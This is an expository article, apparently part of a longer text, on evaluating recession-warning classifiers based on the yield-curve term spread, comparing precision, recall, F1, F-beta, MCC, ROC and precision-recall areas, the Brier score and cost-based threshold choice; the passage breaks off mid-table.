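Claims that an indicator "called every recession" describe its recall at one threshold and for one estimation period. Chinn (2026), in *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024*, estimated a recession probability from the spread and the short-term interest rate, using data up to 2018, and counted any probability above 33% as a warning. The model caught every recession since 1960 except the pandemic one, which Chinn sets aside as atypical, but it also gave a false alarm for 2024. When Chinn re-estimated the model on all the data with the same threshold, it missed the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09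 and still gave the false alarm for 2024.

Precision alone is no safer. Tehranian's elastic net had a precision of 100% and missed ten of 13 recession months.

Precision is an average over all the days on which a rule warns, so it can differ from the chance of a recession after a particular warning. In late September 2026, according to Phillips, the spread was roughly one percentage point, just above the 0.91% threshold. Had it fallen to 0.85%, the rule would have warned of a recession within a year. The rule's precision is 36%, but only 15% of the days with a spread above 0.50% and no higher than 0.91% came within a year before a recession, hardly more than the 13% of all days. The 36% is due in large part to the inverted days, 63% of which came within a year before a recession.

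The recession risk on days without a warning is also an average. Of the 10,454 days with a spread above 0.91%, 165 (1.6%) came in the year before a recession. Many of the 10,454 days had a spread of two or three points, so the risk just above the threshold was probably higher than 1.6%. The risk changes gradually with the spread, but the rule switches between warning and no warning at 0.91%. A forecaster who wants a probability for a particular day needs a model that estimates one.

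### When a score does not exist

Precision is undefined when a classifier gives no warnings, because its denominator is the number of warnings. Tehranian's neural network gave none, so its recall is zero and its precision is undefined. By default, scikit-learn returns 0 for precision in this case and prints a warning message, which is easily left out of a published table. Readers would then take the 0 to mean that every warning was wrong. The user can instead have the function return 1, which is at least as misleading, or "not a number", which correctly marks the precision as undefined.

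Recall is undefined when the test period contains no positive cases, which is common with recessions. The expansion that ended in February 2020 lasted 128 months, so a researcher could test a classifier on ten full years of data without a single recession month. The latest recession in the NBER's chronology ended in April 2020, so any test of current-month classification that starts later also contains no recession. In such periods, precision is zero if the classifier gives any warnings and undefined if it gives none, however good the classifier is, so only the false alarm rate is still informative.

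Setting undefined recall to 0 by default distorts averages most. Suppose a researcher tests a model on five separate periods. Two have no recession, so their recall is undefined, and recall is 0.80 in each of the other three. Counting the two undefined values as 0 gives an average recall of 0.48, while leaving them out gives 0.80. Calculating recall from the total true positives and false negatives across all five periods avoids the problem. It also gives a period with two recession months less weight than one with eighteen.

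## How to read F1 and per-class averages

Researchers rarely work out precision and recall by hand. They give a library function the actual labels and the classifier's labels, and the function prints a table with one row per class and some averages below. In the layout of scikit-learn's *classification_report*, the term spread rule with a threshold of 0% gives this:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Number of cases |
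|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 13,714 |
| Recession | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 2,104 |
| Accuracy | | | 0.90 | 15,818 |
| Macro average | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 15,818 |
| Weighted average | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 15,818 |

The recession row covers the 2,104 positive days and shows precision, recall and an F1 of 0.56. The last column, which scikit-learn calls "support", gives the number of days in each class, which is enough to calculate prevalence.

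The macro average is the unweighted mean of the two class rows, and its recall entry, 0.73, is also called balanced accuracy. The weighted average multiplies each class row by that class's share of the cases and adds the results. Weighted recall therefore always equals accuracy, and the weighted F1 here is 0.867 × 0.94 + 0.133 × 0.56 = 0.89.

Some papers also report a micro average, which pools the counts of both classes before calculating precision, recall and F1. Every wrongly labeled day is a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other, so the pooled false positives and false negatives are both 1,660. Micro precision, recall and F1 therefore all equal the accuracy, 14,158 / 15,818, which is why scikit-learn leaves out the micro average row. A "micro F1" of 0.90 for recession labels is an accuracy of 90%, and the relevant comparison is the 87% accuracy of the never-warn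 rule.

### Weighted F1 and the never-warn rule

Here are the F1 scores of three rules on the same 15,818 days:

| Rule | Recession F1 | Expansion F1 | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0 | 0.929 | 0.464 | 0.805 |
| Warn at or below 0% | 0.558 | 0.940 | 0.749 | 0.890 |
| Warn at or below 0.91% | 0.519 | 0.851 | 0.685 | 0.807 |

The 0.91% rule catches 92% of the days in the year before a recession and the never-warn rule catches none, but their weighted F1 scores are 0.807 and 0.805. By default, scikit-learn rounds to two digits and would print 0.81 for both.

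The expansion class has 87% of the weight in the weighted-average F1. Replacing a classifier that never warns with the 0.91% rule raises recession F1 from 0 to 0.519, which adds 0.069 to the weighted F1. The rule's false alarms lower expansion F1 from 0.929 to 0.851, which subtracts 0.067, so the weighted F1 barely changes. Tehranian's neural network, which never warned, would have had a weighted F1 of 0.81.

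Weighted F1 weights each class's F1 by the class's frequency, so the rare class counts for little. People often choose it because their classes are unbalanced, and scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* describes the weighting as accounting for class imbalance, but most of these users want the rare class to count for more. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, finds that weighted F1 behaves similarly to accuracy and that there is no clear reason to prefer it. An additional error can even raise the score.

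Macro F1 separates the three rules, but it can hide differences between the classes. A macro F1 of 0.75 could come from class scores of 0.94 and 0.56 or from 0.75 and 0.75. Two formulas also share the name. scikit-learn averages the F1 scores of the classes, while some papers average precision and recall over the classes first and then take the harmonic mean. At 0.91% the first formula gives 0.69 and the second gives 0.75. At 0% both give 0.75, so the 0% rule is six points ahead by the first formula and less than one point ahead by the second.

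Opitz reports that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. In at least one language-processing contest, a team trained and validated its model without knowing that the organisers used the other formula. Opitz checked 42 overview papers for such contests, and fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their metric.

With only two classes, there is little need to average. Forecasters want the recession row, and researchers who report a single F1 should specify which row it comes from. By default, scikit-learn's F1 function scores the class labeled 1, so a researcher who codes recessions as 0 would get 0.94 for the 0% rule instead of 0.56.

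### Why F1 is a harmonic mean

Precision and recall have the same numerator, and their harmonic mean divides it by the average of their two denominators:

F1 = TP / ((warnings + positive cases) / 2) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

At 0%, that is 1,048 / ((1,652 + 2,104) / 2) = 0.56.

*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the usual argument for the harmonic mean, which is that, unlike the ordinary mean, it is low whenever precision or recall is low. A rule that warns every day has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.133, so its ordinary mean is 0.567. The 0% rule, which warns when the yield curve is inverted, has a recall of 0.634 and a precision of 0.498, so its ordinary mean is 0.566. The two rules are nearly equal by the ordinary mean, but their harmonic means are 0.23 and 0.56.

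### The floor is not zero

The F1 of 0.23 for warning every day is the floor against which to read a recession F1. The precision of random warnings equals prevalence however many there are, so their F1 rises with the share of days flagged and is highest when the forecaster always warns:

F1 of always warning = 2 × prevalence / (1 + prevalence)

Other scores in the printed table have other floors, and a different trivial rule does best on each:

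| Score | Best rule without skill | Its score | 0% rule | 0.91% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession F1 | always warn | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Macro F1 | warn on a random 13.3% of days | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Weighted F1 | never warn | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy | never warn | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The 0.91% rule is well above the floor on the first two scores, level with it on weighted F1 and below it on accuracy. Without the floors, a reader would probably think a weighted F1 of 0.81 was better than a recession F1 of 0.52.

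The floor moves with prevalence, and so does F1 itself, because precision does. With recall fixed at 0.92 and the false alarm rate at 0.25, the scores are:

| Prevalence | F1 of the classifier | F1 of always warning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 13.3% | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 8.6% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.28 | 0.10 |

A study with an eighteen-month onset window, where prevalence is about 20%, would therefore report an F1 about eleven points higher than a study with a twelve-month window, even if their classifiers were equally good. Lahiri and Yang show algebraically that, other things equal, F scores are lower when the data have fewer positive cases.

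The condition "other things equal" matters because F1's formula does not include true negatives. Suppose the record contained 10,000 more expansion days, none with a warning. The 0% rule's accuracy would rise from 89.5% to 93.6% and its false alarm rate would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%. Its F1 would still be 0.56, even though prevalence would fall from 13.3% to 8.1%. F1 falls with prevalence only if the additional expansion days include the usual proportion of false alarms.

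F1 ignores correct non-warnings, which is mostly an advantage for recessions because adding a decade of steady growth in which no sensible model would have warned can't raise the score. But F1, like precision and recall, is undefined when a test period has no recession and the model correctly gives no warnings. The default value of 0 then gives the model the same score as one that missed every recession.

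### F-beta

F1 counts a false alarm and a missed positive day equally. F-beta generalises it with a parameter, β, which sets how much recall matters relative to precision:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

In terms of counts, this is (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + FP + β²FN), so a missed positive day weighs β² times as much as a false alarm. With β = 2 it weighs four times as much, and with β = 0.5 a quarter as much. Lahiri and Yang looked for the threshold that maximises each version on the full sample:

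| Score | Best threshold | Precision | Recall | Score at that threshold | Score of always warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F0.5 | 0.03% | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| F1 | 0.23% | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| F2 | 0.91% | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

The choice of β determines whether the rule warns only when the yield curve is close to inverted or while ten-year notes still yield almost a percentage point more than three-month bills. Scores in different rows are not comparable. The F2 score is the highest of the three, but a rule that warns every day already gets an F2 of 0.43.

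Lahiri and Yang report a best F0.5 of 0.73. Their formula uses 1.5 instead of 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, so all their F0.5 values are 20% too high. This doesn't change which threshold has the highest F0.5, because every value is off by the same factor.

An additional warning raises Fβ, on average, if its chance of being right is above Fβ / (1 + β²). This is because the denominator of Fβ is the number of warnings plus β² times the number of positive days, so one more warning adds 1 to it, while the numerator grows by (1 + β²) if the warning is right. At the best thresholds in the table, the chance must be above 48% for F0.5, 30% for F1 and 14% for F2, compared with 50% for accuracy and 13.3% for balanced accuracy. The figures for F2 and balanced accuracy are nearly the same, which explains why Lahiri and Yang found that F2 and the Kuipers score were highest at the same threshold in all six of their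 samples.

The probability threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. The threshold is therefore 20% for a poor classifier with a best F1 of 0.40 and 40% for a good one with a best F1 of 0.80. This is a weakness of F1, because a bank's losses from a missed recession do not depend on which classifier it uses. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) shows more generally that no single set of costs and benefits reproduces F1's rankings. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) advises against F-beta altogether and recommends assigning an explicit cost to each type of error.

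Tuning a threshold to maximise one of these scores can also lower recall when positives are rare. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* simulates two overlapping groups and reduces the share of positives without changing either group. The threshold that maximises F1.5 catches 87% of the positives when they are 30% of the data, 72% at 10% and 43% at 1%. Holzmann and Klar, who ran the simulation, consider this a defect and propose modified scores that limit how strict the threshold can become. But the probability at which the tuned rule flags a case also fell, from 0.25 to 0.10. A forecaster who kept warning at 0.25, as would be right if the relative harm of misses and false alarms stayed the same, would have missed even more positives. Whether the lower recall is a defect therefore depends on whether a missed case matters more when positives are rarer.

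### The dispute over the Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four cells of the confusion matrix. It is the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones, one for the warnings and one for what happened:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

MCC is 1 for a perfect classifier, 0 on average for random warnings, and −1 for a classifier that is always wrong. At the four published thresholds, it is 0.50, 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48. For the never-warn rule, the formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as 0.

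Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend MCC over F1 and accuracy in every scientific field, mainly because it is high only when a classifier does well on both classes, whatever their sizes, and does not change if the class names are swapped. In their leading example, 91 of 100 patients are sick, and a classifier labels 99 of the patients sick, including all nine healthy ones. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023), they also recommend MCC over ROC AUC, a popular score that summarises performance over all thresholds. *SoftMCC* (2026) cites recent studies in which MCC was often more reliable than accuracy on unbalanced data, though it says the same of summaries based on precision and recall.

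The example is weaker evidence against F1 than it looks. Labeling all 100 patients sick gives an F1 of 0.953, slightly above the classifier's 0.947, so anyone who compared the score with this floor would have rejected the classifier. The same is true of Chicco and Jurman's other case in which F1 misleads, where 50 patients are sick and 50 are healthy, the classifier's F1 is 0.662, and the floor is 0.667. The positive class isn't rare in either case. Chicco and Jurman also constructed two cases in which about a tenth of the patients are sick, a share similar to that of recessions, and F1 was appropriately low in both (0.17 and 0.29, against MCCs of −0.19 and 0.31).

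F1 and MCC are closely related when the positive class is rare, which is why they tend to agree. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. MCC approaches their geometric mean, √(precision × recall), as true negatives become more numerous and the other three counts stay the same. On the full term spread sample, both scores are highest at a threshold of 0.23%. Lahiri and Yang write that the two scores gave the same threshold in all six of their samples, but the thresholds in their tables match in only four. In the samples ending in 2000 and 2006, MCC is highest at 0.03%, while F1 is highest at 0.08% and 0.21% respectively.

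Lahiri and Yang object that MCC may not suit a user who cares more about recessions than expansions, and their algebra supports this. MCC equals the difference between recall and the false alarm rate, multiplied by a factor that depends on how many warnings the rule gives. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) criticises this factor because it grows as a classifier's decisions become more lopsided, whether or not they are good decisions. The factor is 1.11 at a threshold of 0%, where the rule warns on 10% of days, and 0.72 at 0.91%, where it warns on 34%. Recall minus the false alarm rate is much higher at 0.91% (0.67 against 0.45), yet MCC is slightly lower (0.48 against 0.50).

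At the 0.23% threshold that maximises both F1 and MCC, the rule misses 35% of the days in the year before a recession. Lahiri and Yang expect many users to find the recall at such thresholds unacceptably low, and prefer F2 and the Kuipers score for rare events. An investor who would sell too early after each false alarm could reasonably prefer F0.5.

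## Comparing models and choosing a warning threshold

Precision, recall and F1 describe a classifier at one threshold. Someone comparing two models often hasn't chosen a threshold yet, and the model that is better at one threshold can be worse at another. Forecasters therefore like to compare models over all thresholds and choose a threshold afterwards.

### Two curves from one moving threshold

Take the term spread rule, set its threshold so low that it never warns, and raise it until it warns every day. Recall and the false alarm rate both climb from 0 to 1, while precision falls towards prevalence:

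| Warn when the spread is at or below | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (never warn) | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| 0.15% | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| 0.50% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 0.91% | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 2.91% | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| (always warn) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis, so each row of the table is one point on the curve. Random warnings put every point on the diagonal, where recall equals the false alarm rate, while a good model's curve bends towards the upper left corner. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and random warnings give a flat line where precision equals the prevalence.

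The area under each curve summarizes it in one number. Lahiri and Yang report a ROC area of 0.913 and a precision-recall area of 0.585 for the spread. Random warnings average 0.5 and 0.133, respectively. As a rough check, joining the points in the table with straight lines gives a ROC area of 0.895, slightly less than that of the full daily curve.

The ROC area is the probability that the spread is lower on a randomly chosen positive day than on a randomly chosen negative day, here 91.3%. The precision-recall area is the average precision over all levels of recall.

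### Why the two areas look so different

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, wrote both areas in the same form, which makes the gap between them easier to understand. Go through the 2,104 positive days one at a time and set the threshold at each day's own spread, so that the rule only just warns on that day. Each of these thresholds has a false alarm rate and a precision. Then:

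ROC area = 1 − average false alarm rate

precision-recall area = 1 − average share of warnings that are wrong

The spread has an average false alarm rate of 8.7% and an average share of wrong warnings of 41.5%. The two averages differ because the same false alarms are divided by different totals, as with the 25% and the 64% at the 0.91% threshold.

Loose thresholds also cover more of the ROC curve than of the precision-recall curve. At 0.91% the rule already warns on 34% of days, and few users would want more warnings than that. Thresholds above 0.91% account for more than three quarters of the ROC area but cover only the last 8% of the precision-recall curve's horizontal axis.

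### Does the ROC area flatter a recession model?

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated a classifier on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative cases, and on 1,000 positive and 10,000 negative cases. The ROC curve was the same both times. At one point on the curve, the classifier caught 500 positives in both datasets, but false alarms rose from 160 in the balanced data to 1,600 in the unbalanced data, and precision fell from about 75% to about 25%. They conclude that the ROC plot can give a false impression of how reliable a classifier is when positives are rare. Lahiri and Yang similarly write that ROC "severely overstates" the predictive performance of the term spread. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* repeated the warning about ROC in 2026.

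Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of simulation. They varied the class ratio from one positive per negative to one positive per 99 negatives and found that the ROC area stayed constant, which they consider correct because the classifier had not changed. Anyone who knows the prevalence can use Bayes' rule to calculate precision from a point on the ROC curve.

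The ROC area is computed by comparing pairs of months, one from a recession and one from an expansion, so a model that gives every month the same probability scores 0.5, however rare recessions are. Billakanti and Shin's criticism that a model can reach a high ROC area by doing well in long expansions and poorly in short recessions is therefore wrong, though it is true of accuracy.

The ROC area can rise simply because a sample gains negative cases that are easy to classify. Suppose the record contained 10,000 more expansion days, all with a steeper yield curve than any positive day. The ROC area would rise from 0.913 to 0.950, although the rule would be no better at telling apart the days that are hard to classify. The precision-recall area would stay at 0.585. Richardson and colleagues found the same pattern when they added easy negative cases to a real dataset on antibodies. When they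 added negative cases that resembled the existing ones, the ROC area held steady and the precision-recall area fell. A researcher who extends a recession sample by a calm decade probably adds some days of both kinds, so neither area is safe to compare across samples.

A wider target window raises the precision-recall area, just as it raises precision. For the same spread over the same six decades, Lahiri and Yang report an area of 0.379 with a six-month window (floor about 0.07), 0.585 with twelve months (about 0.13) and 0.682 with eighteen (about 0.20). Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the floor, dividing by it and rescaling the area between the floor and 1. None of these removed the effect of prevalence, because its size depends on the shape of each model's curve.

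The 0.913 is not inflated, but it measures how well the spread ranks days, and a reader who takes it as the reliability of a warning will be badly wrong. The 0.585 is closer to a measure of that reliability, provided it is reported with its floor of 0.133.

### Which mistakes each area rewards

McDermott and colleagues dispute the stronger claim that the precision-recall area is the better way to choose between models whenever positives are rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make this claim, 167 of them without a citation. In their view, it doesn't matter for model choice that ROC areas look high, only whether the area rewards the right improvements.

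Their main argument compares how the two areas change when a model corrects one small mistake. Suppose a negative day sits just ahead of a positive day in the ranking, and an improved model swaps them. The ROC area rises by the same amount wherever the swap happens, but the precision-recall area rises more if the swap is near the top, among the days ranked riskiest. In the running example, a swap near a spread of 0% raises the precision-recall area 5.7 times as much as a swap near 0.91%. The choice between the areas therefore depends on which mistakes matter to the user, not on imbalance alone.

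McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area when misses are expensive or the costs are unknown, and the precision-recall area when false alarms are expensive, as in picking molecules for costly laboratory tests. In a test by Saito and Rehmsmeier, the two measures favored different programs. The programs searched a genome for a type of small gene, with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. One had the best ROC area (0.886) but a precision-recall area of only 0.054. Another had a ROC area of 0.772 but the best precision-recall area (0.106). A laboratory that can check only the top-ranked candidates should prefer the second program.

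This advice is only partly convincing for recession forecasting. A central bank worried about missing recessions will use a looser threshold than 0%, and the precision-recall area gives little weight to mistakes in that range. But the ROC area gives full weight to thresholds at which the rule warns on most days, which no central bank would use. Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial ROC area, which counts only the part of the curve below a chosen false alarm rate, such as 10%. In the running example, a 10% limit would exclude both the 0.50% and the 0.91% thresholds, so a forecaster who cares about recall would need a higher limit.

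Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, doubt that either area suits such a problem. They consider both areas suited to decisions with a quota, such as allocating a limited number of intensive care beds, where only the ranking of patients matters. Recession warnings have no quota, because issuing one this month doesn't prevent issuing another next month. For decisions without a quota, they recommend measuring the cost of errors at the threshold that will be used, or averaging the cost over several thresholds if the right one is uncertain. This is a good argument for not relying on an area alone, but an area is still a useful first check, because no threshold can make a model useful if it ranks months no better than chance.

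### Binarised predictors against raw ones

Billakanti and Shin compared recession models using the area under the precision-recall curve as their main measure of ranking. They turned each of 122 monthly series on the American economy since 1960 into a signal that is 1 when the series is unusually weak by its own historical standards and 0 otherwise. A Philadelphia Fed summary calls an indicator "at-risk" when its signal is 1. A logistic regression then combined the signals into a probability of recession 3, 6 or 12 months ahead.

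They trained each model on data from 1960 to 1989 and forecast January 1990. They then added a month to the training data, forecast the next month, and repeated this through December 2024. The table also shows the same logistic regression on the raw series, a version that condenses those series into eight common factors, and gradient-boosted trees.

| Model | Precision-recall area at 3, 6 and 12 months | ROC area at 3, 6 and 12 months |
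|---|---|---|
| On/off signals, logistic regression | 0.718, 0.370, 0.398 | 0.949, 0.861, 0.826 |
| Raw series, logistic regression | 0.501, 0.286, 0.170 | 0.913, 0.801, 0.753 |
| Eight factors, logistic regression | 0.552, 0.408, 0.314 | 0.923, 0.895, 0.843 |
| Raw series, boosted trees | 0.584, 0.338, 0.351 | 0.920, 0.829, 0.822 |

Billakanti and Shin give the precision-recall floor as 0.086. At three months, the on/off signals raise the precision-recall area from 0.501 to 0.718 and the ROC area from 0.913 to 0.949. The gains are almost the same size in relative terms, so the smaller rise in ROC area is not evidence that it misses most of the improvement. The average false alarm rate falls by 41%, from 8.7% to 5.1%, and the average share of wrong warnings falls by 43%, from 49.9% to 28.2%. ROC areas for rare events tend to cluster near 1, so their distances from 1 are more informative than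 the difference between them.

At twelve months, the eight-factor model has the larger ROC area (0.843 against 0.826), but the on/off model has the larger precision-recall area (0.398 against 0.314). This would be expected if the on/off model does better among the months it rates as riskiest and worse among lower-rated months. With only four recessions in the test period, differences of this size are quite uncertain.

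### The Brier score and calibration

Both areas depend only on the order in which a model ranks months. Halving every probability would leave them unchanged, but it would matter a great deal to a bank that acts on the probabilities. It would also change the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for recession and 0 for expansion. A lower Brier score is better.

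In Billakanti and Shin's results, a logistic regression on the simple share of indicators in the weak state ranks months fairly well, but its probabilities are much too far from the outcomes to use as they stand. At three months, its precision-recall area is 0.541, far above the floor. Its Brier score is 0.151, which is worse than the score of about 0.095 from giving every month a probability of 0.

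Billakanti and Shin split the Brier score at three months by what actually happened:

| | On/off signals, logistic regression | Raw series, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Recession months | 0.222 | 0.513 |
| Expansion months | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| All months | 0.049 | 0.062 |

Squared errors are easier to interpret when converted into the constant probability of recession that would give the same score. In recession months, the on/off model did as well as a constant forecast of 53%, and the boosted trees did as well as one of 28%. In expansion months, the equivalents were 18% and 12%. The boosted trees were more cautious, so they did slightly better in expansions and much worse in recessions. At the six-month horizon, their predicted probability rose only slightly above 20% during the 2001 recession.

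Either row of the split is misleading on its own, because a model that always predicted a 100% chance of recession would score a perfect 0 in recession months and the worst possible 1 in expansion months. The overall score also depends on how common recessions are. The on/off model gains 0.291 per recession month and loses 0.016 per expansion month, so it would lose overall if recessions made up less than about 5% of months.

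The table's totals are consistent only if peak months count as recession months, so the baseline for the precision-recall areas is probably nearer 0.095 than the stated 0.086. This doesn't change any of the comparisons between models.

Billakanti and Shin compare their Brier scores with 0.25, the score from always forecasting 50%. That is easy to beat when recessions are rare. Always forecasting 9.5%, the share of recession months in the test period, scores 0.086. All four models in the earlier table beat 0.086 at three months, with scores from 0.049 to 0.069, but none does at twelve months, where the on/off model comes closest at 0.087. A forecaster in 1990 could not have known the 9.5% share, though. The share from 1960 to 1989 was about 18%, and always forecasting 18% would have scored 0.093, which only the on/off model beats at twelve months.

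### A threshold from costs

Suppose a model says that the probability of recession is p. If the user warns, the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If the user does not warn, it is p × C(miss). Warning is cheaper when the second amount exceeds the first, which happens when

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is five times as harmful, the threshold is 17%, and if it is ten times as harmful, 9%. The boosted trees' probability of recession in 2001, just over 20%, is a miss at the first threshold and a correct warning at the other two.

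The cost of an error is the extra loss compared with making the right decision. Suppose a bank can spend $1 million on preparations that would save it $6 million in a recession. A false alarm costs $1 million. A miss costs $5 million, which is the $6 million the bank would have saved minus the $1 million it would have spent on preparations. The threshold is therefore 1 / (1 + 5), or about 17%.

The formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that recessions follow about 20% of the forecasts of 20%. Both models and human forecasters can fail this test. Lahiri and Wang (2012), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts for GDP Declines Using Alternative Methodologies*, studied the probabilities of falling GDP that professional forecasters give in a regular survey. Even the forecasts for the current quarter and the next two, which had significant skill, were poorly calibrated.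 Users of such forecasts can either correct the probabilities first or choose the threshold directly from past errors.

The second method suits the term spread, which is not a probability at all. Let k be the number of false alarms that are as costly as one miss, and choose the threshold with the lowest FP + k × FN:

| Rule | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn at or below 0% | **1,660** | 5,884 | 11,164 |
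| Warn at or below 0.15% | 1,720 | 5,188 | 9,523 |
| Warn at or below 0.50% | 2,407 | **4,115** | 6,250 |
| Warn at or below 0.91% | 3,590 | 4,250 | **5,075** |
| Never warn | 2,104 | 10,520 | 21,040 |
| Always warn | 13,714 | 13,714 | 13,714 |

Of the four thresholds, 0% is best when k is below 1.3, 0.15% when k is between 1.3 and 2.6, 0.50% when k is between 2.6 and 5.5, and 0.91% when k is higher. A user therefore needs only a rough estimate of k. For example, 0.50% is the best choice for anyone who believes that a miss is three to five times as bad as a false alarm.

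This agrees with the formula for probabilities, which requires at least 17% of the extra warnings to be right when k = 5. If the threshold is raised from 0.15% to 0.50%, 28% of the extra warnings are right. If it is raised further to 0.91%, only 15% of the additional warnings are right, so a user with k = 5 should stop at 0.50%.

The method treats every missed day as equally harmful, which is a simplification, because a bank that was warned in March loses little if the rule gives no warning in April. Choosing k directly is simpler than setting it through the β of F-beta, and it often removes the need to resample the training data just to get more warnings.

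Users who are unsure about their costs can average over them. Flores and colleagues show that the Brier score is, up to a constant factor, the average cost of a model's errors over every possible cost ratio, if the best threshold is used for each ratio. This average includes implausible ratios, such as those that make a false alarm far worse than a miss, so they propose a version that averages only over plausible thresholds. For example, a range from 5% to 20% covers users who consider a miss 4 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Flores and colleagues also found that few researchers judge classifiers by the Brier score, which appeared in fewer than 15% of 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024.

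### The Kuipers score and warning too often

The Kuipers score, recall minus the false alarm rate, is the vertical distance between the ROC curve and the diagonal. For the spread, it peaks at 0.67, at a threshold of 0.91%. Like balanced accuracy, it implies a k of 6.5 here. At that k, warning every day and never warning produce the same loss, and the Kuipers score is the share of that loss a rule avoids, so the 0.91% rule avoids 67% of it.

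A user with k = 6.5 can rely on the score, but a user with k = 5 can't, because the weighted errors are then lower at 0.50% than at 0.91%. Descriptions of a threshold often leave the choice of k unclear. Econbrowser's *Receiver operating characteristics curve* reports that the economists Travis Berge and Òscar Jordà put equal weight on the two kinds of error and arrived at a threshold of −0.82 for the Chicago Fed's index of national activity. That could mean equal weight on the two error rates, which is the Kuipers score and counts a missed recession month several times as much as a false alarm, or equal weight on each wrong month, which is k = 1. The two can lead to very different thresholds.

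With k = 5, the best of the four rules gives 3,657 warnings for 2,104 positive days, an excess of 74%. Lahiri and Yang advise accepting this bias for rare events. The number of warnings can be biased even when the probabilities behind them are calibrated. If a calibrated model gives a 20% chance of recession on each of 100 days, about 20 of those days will turn out positive. Staying silent on all 100 produces about 20 misses, which is as bad as 100 false alarms when k = 5. Warning on all 100 produces about 80 false alarms, so the user is better off warning, even though about four in five of the warnings will be wrong.

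### Set the threshold on past data only

Choosing a threshold on the same data used to measure its performance relies on information that forecasters would not have had at the time, and this can change the choice substantially. In Lahiri and Yang's successive samples, each starting in 1962, the threshold with the highest Kuipers score was 0.20% on data up to July 1980 and 0.21% on data up to July 1989. It rose to 0.91% on data up to March 2000 and stayed there in all later samples.

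A forecaster who looked for the best threshold in 1989 would therefore have been using 0.21% when the 1990 recession began. Keeping that threshold through 2021 would give a Kuipers score of about 0.57 and a recall of about 0.65 on the full sample. The published Kuipers score of 0.67 and recall of 0.92 come from a threshold that nobody using this method would have picked before the 1990s.

The jump from 0.21% to 0.91% probably doesn't mean that the economy changed that abruptly. Several thresholds often score almost equally well, and a little new data can change which one scores highest. In Lahiri and Yang's quarterly data up to 2006, the F2 score is 0.69 at a threshold of 0.27% and 0.68 at 0.93%, but moving from the lower threshold to the higher one raises recall from 0.76 to 0.92 and lowers precision from 0.50 to 0.34. When two thresholds score that closely, the harm that missed recessions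 and false alarms would do to the user is a better basis for choosing than a difference of 0.01 in the score.

To test a threshold fairly, a forecaster first fixes k and finds the threshold with the lowest cost on data up to some date. The forecaster then applies it unchanged to later months, reports only the errors from those months, and repeats the exercise as new data arrive. Billakanti and Shin took a similar approach to the cut-offs for their on/off signals, setting them on data from 1960 to 1989 and then freezing them.

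The data for choosing the threshold must also end well before the forecast date. With a twelve-month onset target, a forecaster can't yet label months in the latest year as negative, because a recession may still begin within twelve months of them. The NBER's delay in announcing recessions adds several more months. A forecaster choosing a threshold in December 2026 should therefore use labels no later than about the middle of 2025.

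## How much a handful of recessions can show

A forecaster who fixed a threshold at the end of July 1989 and applied it through November 2021 would have more than 8,500 days of results but only four recessions. The full running example has the same problem. Its 2,104 positive days are eight blocks of 263 consecutive days, one before each recession, and the days within a block are far from independent. If the yield curve was inverted yesterday, it is almost certainly inverted today, and both days have the same label because they precede the same recession.

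### Thousands of days, eight recessions

Lahiri and Yang scored the spread separately for each recession, with a threshold of 0.2% for the first four and 0.9% for the last four. They used the days from two years before each recession began (one year for 1981–82) until it ended.

| Recession | Recall in the year before | False alarm rate on the other days |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–70 | 77% | 23% |
| 1973–75 | 52% | 36% |
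| 1980 | 100% | 31% |
| 1981–82 | 76% | 9% |
| 1990–91 | 85% | 33% |
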